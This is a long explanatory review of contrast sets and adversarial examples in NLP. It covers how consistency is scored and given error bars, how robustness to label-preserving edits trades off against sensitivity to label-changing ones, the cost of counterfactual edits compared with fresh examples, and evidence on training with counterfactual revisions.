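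Mistakes within a set are usually related, though. BoolQ has 339 edits in 70 sets, or nearly five per original. RoBERTa got about 98 of the edits wrong, but its consistency of 59% means it failed only 29 sets, so those sets must average at least 3.4 wrong edits each. RoBERTa may have misunderstood some passages altogether. It may also have repeated its answer to the original, which would make every edit with the opposite answer wrong.

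One remedy for different chance levels is to rescale the score:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Correcting for chance gives guessing a score of 0 and a perfect model a score of 1. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, applies this correction to questions with several parts that must all be right. The chance level is the product of the chances of guessing each part correctly. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar correction because its tests offer different numbers of answers.

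On WinoGrande, RoBERTa scores 71.5% on single sentences and 58.5% on pairs. The correction changes these scores to 43% and 45%, so the drop disappears. On the original schemas, a drop from 79% to 73% remains after correction. The correction removes only the effect of guessing, so it can't make sets of different sizes fully comparable.

### Other ways to score the same answers

Two models' consistency differs partly because of how accurate they are on the originals. To separate this from the effect of the edit, researchers can measure accuracy on the edits whose originals the model got right. The parser got 97 originals right, and 26 of their edits (27%). For the 53 originals it got wrong, it got 43 of the edits right (81%). A parser that used the content of the edited phrase would not do so much better on edits whose originals it got wrong.

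This conditional score can make comparisons between models unfair, because a weak model may get only the easiest originals right and so be scored on edits that are easier, on average, than a strong model's. Scoring both models only on edits of originals they both got right avoids this, but may leave few sets.

All-or-nothing scoring can also be too strict for large sets, especially if some labels are doubtful. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) alters the answer choices to make several versions of each question, and uses an adjustable threshold for how many the model must get right, such as 80%. With contrast sets, a lower threshold could let a model that always repeats the same answer pass a set of six in which five examples share a label.

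"Consistency" often has another meaning. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, it means the tendency to give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A model that ignores every edit is perfectly consistent in this sense. Jiang and Zhai also use pairs whose correct answer stays the same, but they require both answers to be right. On the longest ordering puzzles in their main test, GPT-4.1 solved the original version of 77.5% of the puzzles and both versions of 56.8%. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" gets half of these pairs right, but it gets none right when the edit changes the answer.

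*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs a solvable problem with a flawed version of it, and a model succeeds only if it solves the first and rejects the second. When warned about possible flaws, five models together succeeded on 39 of 45 pairs. A model that rejected every problem, or answered every one, would have scored zero.

### Margins of error

The examples in a contrast set share most of their text, so they give less independent information than the same number of separate examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats related questions as clusters. If n is the number of questions, s a score and s̄ the average score, the squared standard error becomes

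SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the usual standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the usual one 0.44.

Contrast consistency is simpler, because each set gives a single result, right or wrong. If c is the consistency and N the number of sets, the standard error is √(c(1 − c)/N). For BoolQ, with 70 sets, the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. Setting N to 339, the number of edits, would wrongly shrink the margin to 5 points.

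The usual standard error can be too large for accuracy on pairs with opposite labels. A model that always gives the same answer is right on exactly one example in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% whichever pairs are in the test. For the parser's accuracy over all 300 sentences, the usual standard error is 2.9 points and the clustered standard error is 2.0 points.

When the formula is hard to apply, software such as *evalci* (2026) estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered errors. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

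Miller also advises comparing two models question by question. For contrast sets, this means subtracting one model's result from the other's on each set and computing the standard error of the average difference. Sets that are hard for both models then add less noise to the comparison.

### What a fair report includes

A report should state how many sets there are, how large they are and whether the original counts towards consistency. It should give accuracy on the originals and edits separately, using only originals that have edits, and show the chance level beside the consistency. For pairs, it can also give the number with both answers right, exactly one right and neither right. These counts take up little space, and readers can work out most other scores from them. The parser got both answers right on 26 of 150 pairs, exactly one right on 114 and neither right on 10. Its consistency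 was 17.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 24% and a chance level of 25%.

Reports should also include human consistency. Gardner and colleagues published only human accuracies, but for IMDb these give a lower bound on consistency. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so they must have got both versions right in at least 88.2% of pairs, about 10 points more than BERT's reported consistency.

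## Contrast sets and adversarial examples test opposite errors

A contrast set detects when a model keeps its answer even though an edit has changed the gold label. Adversarial examples exploit the opposite mistake, where a model changes its answer even though the gold label has stayed the same. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

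In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) made both kinds of edit to the same example. They had trained BERT to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. One question was "What's the main difference between digital and analog?", and a program changed single words in the other. The percentages are BERT's confidence in its answer.

| The other question | Correct answer | BERT's answer |
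|---|---|---|
| What's the difference between analog and digital system? | Same | Same (92.2%) |
| What's the difference between analog and digitized system? | Same | Different (92.3%) |
| What's the sameness between analog and digital system? | Different | Same (97.6%) |

BERT changed its answer over "digitized", which barely affects the meaning, and kept it when "sameness" turned the question around. If f(x) is the model's answer, o(x) is the correct answer and the model starts out right, the errors on an edited example x′ are:

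- oversensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although o(x′) = o(x)
- insensitivity: f(x′) = f(x), although o(x′) ≠ o(x)

### A distracting sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the classic attack on text models. It used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. One question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model's output was then Jeff Dean.

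A program made these sentences by swapping words in the question for antonyms or similar names and numbers, then combining the result with a made-up answer. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the real answer. For each question, the attack tried up to five versions and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

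Choosing the worst sentence for each model explains only part of the drop. On the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely, the average score fell from about 76 to 31 with the worst sentence added and to 43 with one picked at random. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a randomly picked sentence added.

The correct answer stays the same, so these are adversarial examples. But Jia and Liang attribute the models' errors to insensitivity to meaning, because the models treated a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV as if it were about Super Bowl XXXIII.

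### When training against one error makes the other worse

Researchers first studied adversarial examples mainly in images, where noise too faint to see can change a classifier's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied how much of an image can change without affecting the answer. They built a reversible network that turns an image into a list of numbers, uses some of them as class scores and ignores the rest when classifying. They then combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. A gradient-based version of the attack produced similar failures in a standard network.

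A model is excessively invariant when its prediction stays the same even though the right answer has changed. "Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces this partly to the usual training objective. Once a few features predict the label well, using the others barely reduces the training loss, even if those features also matter to the correct answer. Text models rely on annotation artifacts for the same reason.

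The usual defence against adversarial examples trains a classifier to keep its answer under every change up to some size ε. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that this can cause excessive invariance, where the classifier keeps its answer even though the right answer has changed. Suppose that changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, while moving the 3 slightly to one side changes far more pixels and leaves it a 3. If ε is less than 20 pixels, the classifier may still change its answer when the 3 moves, but if ε is 20 pixels or more, it is trained to ignore the change from 3 to 5, so no choice of ε rules out both errors.

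A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But anyone with such a measure could classify a new image by finding the nearest labeled one, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used another team's classifier, which was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original digit on at least 87% of the test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made 100 edits within that limit by program and 50 by hand, then asked people what digits they saw. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier gave the original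 digit for 96% of the automatic edits, as expected from the guarantee, but matched people's answers on only 63%. On the handmade edits it matched them on 12%, which is about chance for ten digits.

An undefended classifier agreed with people on 51% of the automatic edits that had changed the digit people saw, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended classifiers. These figures come from a few dozen images. However, Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers to resist increasingly large changes, and the classifiers' accuracy on label-changing edits fell as the size of those changes, ε, rose. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that defended classifiers were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than undefended ones.

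A classifier can be this insensitive and still score well on MNIST because the digits are centred and cleaned up. A crude feature such as the number of bright pixels therefore predicts an 8 fairly well, even after small changes to the image. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images made defended classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed less often than the undefended one.

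Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in text. They trained models on MNLI with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms. They measured how often a synonym attack could change a model's correct answer, and how often swapping in one antonym left its answer unchanged. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training | Synonym attack succeeds (%): BERT / RoBERTa | Antonym attack succeeds (%): BERT / RoBERTa |
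|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 / 30.9 | 57.5 / 55.9 |
| SAFER | 10.6 / 10.0 | 63.3 / 67.2 |
| A2T, another defence against synonym attacks | 21.7 / 19.8 | 56.5 / 56.8 |
| Balanced, with synonyms and antonyms | 25.7 / 27.5 | 34.3 / 33.0 |

SAFER made the models much less sensitive to synonyms and somewhat less sensitive to antonyms. A2T protected less against synonyms but barely changed the antonym results, so the trade-off depends on the method and on how strongly it protects against synonyms.

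Chen and colleagues' own method reduced both errors compared with ordinary training. It trains a model to represent an example similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. But the training and test antonyms come from the same kind of automatic swap, so the model may partly have learned to react to that swap. Some swaps also leave the gold label unchanged. For example, "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still entails "we should have some outdoor activities" if "great" becomes "bad", so a model that still answers "entailment" is right.

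### Examples written against a live model

People can also write test examples while watching a model's answers and keep the ones it gets wrong. Like adversarial examples, these are chosen because the model fails on them. But as in a contrast set, a person decides the correct label, which needn't match the label of any earlier example.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected inference examples this way in three rounds. A crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and saw the model's probabilities. If the model predicted the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and up to ten in the later rounds. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled the model. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and used that model in the next round.

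"Adversarial NLI" argues that a test can keep up with improving models if people keep writing new examples to fool them, whereas a fixed benchmark soon becomes too easy. In the first round, 18.3% of attempts produced a confirmed model error. By the third round, this had fallen to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages, and the average number of tries per passage had risen from 3.4 to 7.4.

The main objection to writing a test against a particular model is that the test reflects that model's quirks, which is why Gardner and colleagues left models out. Nie and colleagues tried to avoid this in the later rounds by picking a model at random from a group of RoBERTa models for each attempt. Their first round gives some idea of the effect. BERT scored 0% on its test set by construction, while a RoBERTa trained on the same two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6%. RoBERTa was the stronger model, but 47.6% was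 still far below its 92.6% on SNLI, so it shared many of the weaknesses that workers found in BERT.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the objection with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They mostly used each model in turn to remove easy examples from existing tests, rather than having people write new ones. Every model scored lower on the remaining examples, but the score of the model used as the filter dropped most. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and examples whose labels people disagreed about were more likely to remain. They also saw signs that the targeted model was at a disadvantage on two sets that people had written against live models, including Adversarial NLI.

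People also write different questions when they are trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a second model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and got the same base pay, and workers earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled a model.

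The comparison with BERT used three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with equal numbers of questions for each passage. BERT gave the exact answer to 42.6% of SQuAD questions after training on questions that had fooled it, 51.9% after training on a random sample of questions from the same workers, and 56.4% after training on questions from workers who had no model to fool. Questions from the workers with no model to fool also gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 out-of-distribution datasets. But on tests that another team had written to fool live models, training on the adversarial questions usually worked better, by 6 to 10 points for RoBERTa.

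Workers trying to fool BERT seem to have avoided questions it was good at answering. Questions beginning with "when" appeared 148 times in a sample of ordinary questions but only 50 times in an equally large sample of questions that had fooled it. A test collected this way has too few of the questions the target model answers well, so its score is a poor estimate of how a model does on the task as a whole.

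More rounds of adversarial data collection may reduce the slant. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected inference data over 20 rounds, updating the model after each one. They tested the trained models on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without a model. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but by the end the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. All the training and test examples were about the same ten passages, so it isn't clear that the advantage would hold for a whole task.

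### What each test shows about the decision boundary

If a model changes its answer after an edit that preserves the correct label, its decision boundary separates two examples that belong on the same side. The opposite error is to keep the same answer after an edit that changes the correct label, which means the boundary fails to separate two examples that belong on different sides. You can't tell which error the model made from an isolated wrong answer, such as one from Adversarial NLI. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same misclassified input can count as either error, depending on which original you compare it with.

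A model can pass either kind of test and fail the other. A model that always answers "positive" has no adversarial examples, since no edit changes its answer, but it fails every pair of reviews with opposite labels. A model that classifies every original review correctly and switches its answer whenever the text changes passes all of those pairs, but correcting a typo makes its answer wrong. A test that uses label-changing edits is therefore better evidence that a model responds to meaning if it also includes edits of about the same size that keep the label.

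### Both errors in recent models

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) made both kinds of edit to 50 programming problems and gave them to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran the models' code on the tests for the original problems. When they deleted more and more of a problem's description, the code still passed in 85% of cases, about as often as with the full text. When they changed a key word, such as "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests. Models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better on these edits.

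The 54% probably overstates how often the models adapted correctly, because a broken program would also fail the original tests. Memorisation may explain much of the rest, since the problems are public and the deletions left descriptive function names in place. Hiding those names lowered the pass rate by 10 to 21 points, depending on the kind of edit, which suggests that the models had often recognised a familiar problem and reused its solution.

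*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the two errors separately in models that score how well a caption fits an image. If s(I, c) is the score of caption c for image I, oversensitivity is the average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)| over paraphrases c′. Sensitivity to meaning is the share of label-changing edits c† for which s(I, c) > s(I, c†).

Newer language models can still be oversensitive. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models when words in a prompt changed or extra context appeared. Such drops are hard to interpret if the rewording also changed the correct answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, deals with this by counting only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite. In those cases, colourful language still lowered a Qwen model's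 accuracy from 78.5% to 67.1%.

*Compared to What?* (2026) compares each targeted edit with a harmless edit of similar size. For a targeted edit such as changing a patient's gender, GPT-5.2 writes a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. If the paraphrase changes the output of the model being tested just as much, the effect of the targeted edit is no evidence that gender mattered. When the shares don't match, the paraphrase always changes too few words, which can make the targeted edit look more important than it is.

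The same control is useful for studying a model's internal representations. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), edits that changed the meaning altered these representations more than superficial control edits did, but rewrites that preserved the meaning sometimes altered them even more.

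## What an edit costs compared with a fresh example

Writing a label-changing edit and checking its new label takes time that could go into collecting ordinary examples. That time matters much more when the edits are for training, where ordinary examples are a real alternative. They are a poor substitute in a test because they tend to repeat the artifacts the test is meant to avoid.

### Minutes and dollars

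In their pilot studies, Kaushik and colleagues found that crowdworkers spent about 5 minutes on each revised film review and 4 minutes on each revised inference sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision, or $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for inference, and $0.15 for each check of an inference label. The whole study cost $10,778, or about 94 cents for each of the 2,440 revised reviews and 9,064 revised pairs in the final data. That total also covered checks, discarded work and a second revision of every review, which the researchers mostly left out of the final data.

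Gardner and colleagues report that their experts took 1 to 3 minutes per edit on most benchmarks, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. A parse took about 15 minutes, or 250 hours for 1,000. They also give the total hours, including checks, for seven benchmarks, and the last column is calculated from those totals.

| Benchmark | Edits | Hours | Minutes per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 947 | 16 | 1.0 |
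| MC-TACO | 646 | 12 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | 339 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Quoref | 700 | 35 | 3.0 |
| MATRES | 401 | 25 | 3.7 |
| ROPES | 974 | 65 | 4.0 |
| IMDb | 588 | 70 | 7.1 |

Reviews probably took longest because an editor has to read a long text and reverse several opinions in it. The time also depends on the kind of edit. In NLVR2, changing the sentence took about 30 seconds and replacing a photograph took about two minutes.

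### A fixed budget

Whether edits are good value for training also depends on the price of a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* using BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Crowdworkers saw a question, its passage and the gold label, and flipped the answer by adding or removing at most four words in the question. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) became "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes).

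Workers kept producing edits until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer, even if it still answered correctly. Other workers then checked the questions in two rounds. In the first, three people answered each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred", and could see all the versions of a question together. In the second, people saw each question alone, because an edit has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the original. Khashabi and colleagues dropped questions that people disagreed about or couldn't answer from the passage. This left 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each made up of an original and its edits.

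They call the price of an edit divided by the price of a new question the cost ratio, r. If a new question costs 1 unit, a cluster of c questions costs 1 for the original and r for each of the c − 1 edits. A budget b therefore buys C clusters, where

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C.

With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, this gives:

| Cost ratio r | Cost of one cluster | Clusters | Questions in total |
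|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | about 2,140 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 750 | about 3,000 |

The same budget buys 1,500 separate questions. If an edit costs 60% as much as a new question (r = 0.6), a team that writes originals and then edits them gets 43% more questions but only about a third as many originals.

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on both kinds of dataset and tested it on the 339 expert edits of BoolQ, the original BoolQ test set and 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading test. Clusters of four gave better value when r was about 0.6 or less, but the size of the gain is less clear because the paper gives different figures. For r = 0.6, its introduction reports gains of 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC, while a figure caption gives 3% to 5%. For r = 0.33, the results section gives about 10% and 5%. A gain of 5 points on MultiRC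 would be 13 questions.

At r = 1, edits brought little or no advantage. With 3,700 training questions in total, cluster size made no difference on two of the three tests, so about 950 originals with their edits were as useful there as 3,700 separate questions. This suggests that the gains at lower ratios come mainly from having more questions, and that an edited question is about as useful as a new one. Khashabi and colleagues see a use for edits even when they cost as much as new questions, if originals are scarce, as in languages with little text.

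Those experiments used small samples. The appendix also gives RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all the available data, without matching the cost:

| Training questions | Original BoolQ | Crowdworkers' edited set | Expert edits | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Edited set | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

Training on the edited set alone improved results on MultiRC but lowered the score on ordinary BoolQ questions by 7.5 points, and it didn't help on the expert edits. Adding the edited set to BoolQ worked much better, though the combined set is also larger. The 68.7% in the first row is partly due to choosing edits on which a RoBERTa model had low confidence. The edited questions were no harder for people, who answered 89.4% of them correctly, compared with 89.0% on BoolQ.

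Comparisons at equal cost are still uncommon. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human or Synthetic?* that studies of human and machine-made training data usually match the number of examples instead. They estimate that a human preference judgement costs about $1.30 and a machine-made one 1 to 2 cents.

### The price of a new question

The ratio of 0.33 comes from dividing $0.20, the cost per question in the edited dataset, by $0.60, the assumed cost of a new question. Khashabi and colleagues didn't know what BoolQ had cost, and wrote only that a typical question "might cost" $0.60. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so nobody was paid to write them.

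The price of a fresh question varies widely across other datasets. *DROP* (2019) reports $60,000 for 96,567 questions, including checks, or 62 cents each. For *SQuAD* (2016), workers earned $9 an hour and had 4 minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions, so a question could cost as little as 12 cents. At that price, a 20-cent edit would have a cost ratio of 1.7. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), writers earned $2.00 per question, which would put the ratio at 0.1. These datasets differ in wages and difficulty, so none of them gives the true ratio for BoolQ. A useful ratio needs both prices from the same task and the same pool of workers.

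*CoSIm* (2022), a test of reasoning about imagined changes to a scene, comes close to this. Writing a question and writing a change to the scene each took about 2 minutes and paid $0.35. TORQUE provides weaker evidence that modifying a question is easier than writing a new one. Ning and colleagues paid 50 cents for each extra question, whether a worker wrote it from scratch or modified an earlier one, and they expected this to encourage modifications. Half of the questions are modifications, but the instructions also asked for them, so this doesn't prove that workers found them easier.

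For inference, edits look more expensive than fresh examples. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, paid 30 to 40 cents for each new hypothesis, aiming for $15 an hour. That implies 1.2 to 1.6 minutes per hypothesis, compared with the 4 minutes that Kaushik's workers spent on a revised sentence. An edit would cost about 1.6 to 2.2 times as much and take about 2.5 to 3.3 times as long. The workers and instructions differed, but the gap is large, and a worker who writes three hypotheses for one premise has to read the premise only once.

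Film reviews are an extreme case because a new labeled example from IMDb costs almost nothing. Edits can't be cheaper than that, so they are worth buying only if they teach a model something that thousands of extra reviews don't.

An edit can cost less per example when several questions share the passage. For *CONDAQA*, a reading test about negation, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had each worker edit a passage in three ways, write at least three questions and answer them for all four versions. The task paid $8 and produced at least 12 examples, at no more than 67 cents each. One of the three edits was a paraphrase, so not every example has a new label. Reversing the negation changed the answers to 77.7% of questions, and changing its scope changed 70.6%. The price excludes the researchers' own work, which included more than 15 rounds of feedback over about seven months.

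### Does starting from existing text save time?

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues had the same pool of professional annotators write hypotheses from scratch and edit supplied text. In the baseline, which followed the MNLI procedure, annotators filled three empty boxes with one hypothesis for each label. In one editing version, each box already contained a copy of the premise, and in another it contained a similar sentence from Wikipedia. Annotators could change or delete this text. Of two further versions, one used whole paragraphs as premises and the other added a second premise as a constraint. Each method produced 8,500 training examples.

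Bowman and colleagues expected the pre-filled text boxes to speed up the work, but all five methods took 3 to 4 minutes per premise. Annotators had also received more feedback by the time they reached the later methods, which should have favoured editing over the baseline. Typing probably took little time compared with reading the premise and thinking of a suitable hypothesis.

Editing reduced artifacts. A model given only the hypotheses scored 57.9% on the baseline data, 40.4% when writers started from the premise, and 45.1% when they started from a similar sentence. The strong link between negation and contradiction also largely disappeared.

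The edited data had fewer artifacts but was still less useful as training data for other tasks. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The average score was 72.2 with the baseline data, 69.6 with edited premises and 70.3 with edited similar sentences, compared with 67.3 without any inference data. The order was the same for XLNet, a second model, but the gaps were smaller.

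Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, cite this study when they assume that an edit takes about as long as a new example. Their conclusion that crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data depends on both that assumption and their own comparison of datasets of equal size.

The study supports the assumption only indirectly. Its annotators started from a loose sentence, whereas someone writing a counterfactual revision starts from a finished, labeled example. Finding the smallest change could take longer than writing freely, or having a complete example could make the work quicker. The reported times are also rough, so the real difference could be as large as 3 minutes against 4. Even then r would be 0.75, above the level at which Khashabi and colleagues found a benefit. For short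 inference sentences, the assumption is reasonable and may even favor edits. The study offers little evidence about questions on long passages, where a worker who has already read the passage can change "first" to "last" in seconds.

### Test sets and training sets

A test set only has to be large enough to support a conclusion. With 500 contrast sets, the 95% margin of error on contrast consistency is at most about 4.4 percentage points. If each set needs one 2-minute edit, the editing takes about 17 hours. At 4 minutes each, the 6,664 revised inference pairs in Kaushik's training set would take 444 hours, and a larger model or a broader task may need many more pairs.

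A team that edits an existing test set pays only for the edits, since it already has the originals. In training, the money spent on edits could buy new examples instead.

Test examples need more checking than training examples, because a wrong label does more harm in a small test than among thousands of training examples. Ravichander and colleagues had five people answer every test question and discarded 1,160 questions, but didn't do this for the training data. Bowman and colleagues skipped a second check so they could spend their budget on more examples. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, five votes on a question cost $2.00, as much as writing it.

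An edit needs as much checking as a new question, so careful checking also brings the ratio of their costs closer to 1. Suppose an edit costs 20 cents to write, a new question costs 60 cents, and each needs another 40 cents of checking. The totals are 60 cents and $1.00, so r rises from 0.33 to 0.6. With machine-written edits, checking can easily become the larger expense. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports a cost of $162 for generating about 4,000 edited chart pairs, or 4 cents each, whereas workers on *WANLI* (2022) earned 12 cents for each machine-written inference pair they reviewed.

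## Does training on counterfactual revisions help on new data?

At equal cost, revisions are worth buying for training only if they improve results on new data more than fresh examples do. Kaushik and colleagues reported gains on product and restaurant reviews in 2019. A 2021 paper explains why such gains should occur and reports more of them for sentiment, but a 2020 paper finds none for natural language inference.

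### Why revisions should help

In their 2021 paper, Kaushik and colleagues start from a linear model with one causal feature, x₁, and one non-causal feature, x₂. In a film review, x₁ could be the amount of praise and x₂ the amount of talk about romance. A hidden common cause z, such as the film's budget, affects both, but the label y depends only on x₁:

x₁ = bz + u₁
x₂ = cz + u₂
y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent random variation. Least-squares regression, which finds the weights that best predict y, gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero. x₂ correlates with the label but adds no information beyond x₁.

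This changes if the regression sees only a noisy measurement of x₁. Because x₁ and x₂ both depend on z, x₂ now helps to fill in what the noise has hidden. Suppose that a, b, c and the variances of z and the u terms are all 1, and that the measurement noise has variance s. The general formula then reduces to

weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)
weight of x₂ = s / (3 + 2s).

Without noise the weights are 1 and 0. At s = 3 they are equal, and as s grows they approach 0 and ½. A network trained on limited data represents the words of a review imperfectly, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this has an effect similar to that of measurement noise, even though the words themselves are recorded exactly.

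An editor who reverses a review's verdict changes x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. Like the word "horror" in the 2019 data, x₂ then stops predicting the label, so its weight is zero no matter how noisily x₁ is measured.

Other ways of making extra examples may not break the link. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) discusses pictures of digits in which each digit usually has its own colours. Pasting together patches from several pictures doesn't help, because each patch still shows part of a digit in its usual colours.

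Breaking the link between a non-causal feature and the label helps only if that feature stops predicting the label in the new data. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a connection between genre and sentiment in book reviews may fail in reviews of kitchen appliances but hold in reviews of audiobooks.

### Replacing words with noise

Under the linear model, if the words that editors change correspond to x₁, adding noise to them should make a classifier rely more on the other words and do worse on new data. Adding noise to the other words should have the opposite effect. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues took the 1,700 original reviews, replaced one group of words or the other with random words, and trained classifiers on the result. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced the whole group.

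| Words replaced | SVM: IMDb / Yelp | BERT: IMDb / Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Words the editors had changed | −11 / −28.7 | −18.4 / −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 / +1.5 | −16.1 / −13.6 |

The SVM started at 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. Without the edited words, it still scored about 77% on IMDb but only 51% on Yelp, where guessing would score 50%. The remaining words therefore helped it judge film reviews but not restaurant reviews. Replacing those other words instead removed far more text, yet the SVM did slightly better on Yelp than it had at the start.

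BERT did worse on Yelp in both cases, but the drop was much smaller without the unedited words than without the edited ones. The difference was also smaller for an SVM trained on Zaidan's reviews. Its score on Yelp fell by 16.9 points without the phrases highlighted in those reviews and by 14.6 without the rest of the text. When Kaushik and colleagues used a network's attention weights or gradients to choose the words, the results no longer matched the prediction.

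These experiments support the assumption that editors pick out words whose meaning carries over to new data. They don't measure what a classifier gains by training on the revisions.

Kaushik and colleagues compared human revisions with the output of four style-transfer programs, which rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. They also trained on 3,400 original reviews, to match the total number of originals and human revisions. The style-transfer row shows the best result from the four programs in each case.

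| Training reviews | Amazon: SVM / BERT | Twitter: SVM / BERT | Yelp: SVM / BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 74.5 / 80.0 | 63.1 / 72.6 | 81.9 / 84.3 |
| Originals and style transfer | 74.3 / 78.4 | 62.8 / 79.3 | 81.3 / 84.7 |
| Originals and human revisions (3,400) | 79.3 / 83.3 | 66.8 / 82.8 | 85.6 / 86.6 |

When two more classifiers were included, training with human revisions beat training on the larger set of originals in all 12 comparisons. Training with style-transfer revisions did so in only 8 of 48. The style-transfer programs date from 2017 to 2020, so the result is weak evidence about whether people still need to write the revisions.

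### No advantage on inference

Huang and colleagues ran the corresponding comparison on inference pairs. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 originals and revisions from 2019, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They drew five samples of ordinary pairs and trained 20 models on each training set, because results from such small sets vary a lot from run to run.

On MNLI, adding revisions to the original training data improved the typical model's performance, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs did.

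A revision repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh example. The ordinary set contained 60,200 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the set with revisions and 21,500 in the originals alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on the set with revisions may work better than training on the originals alone simply because its language is more varied, in which case the changed labels contributed little.

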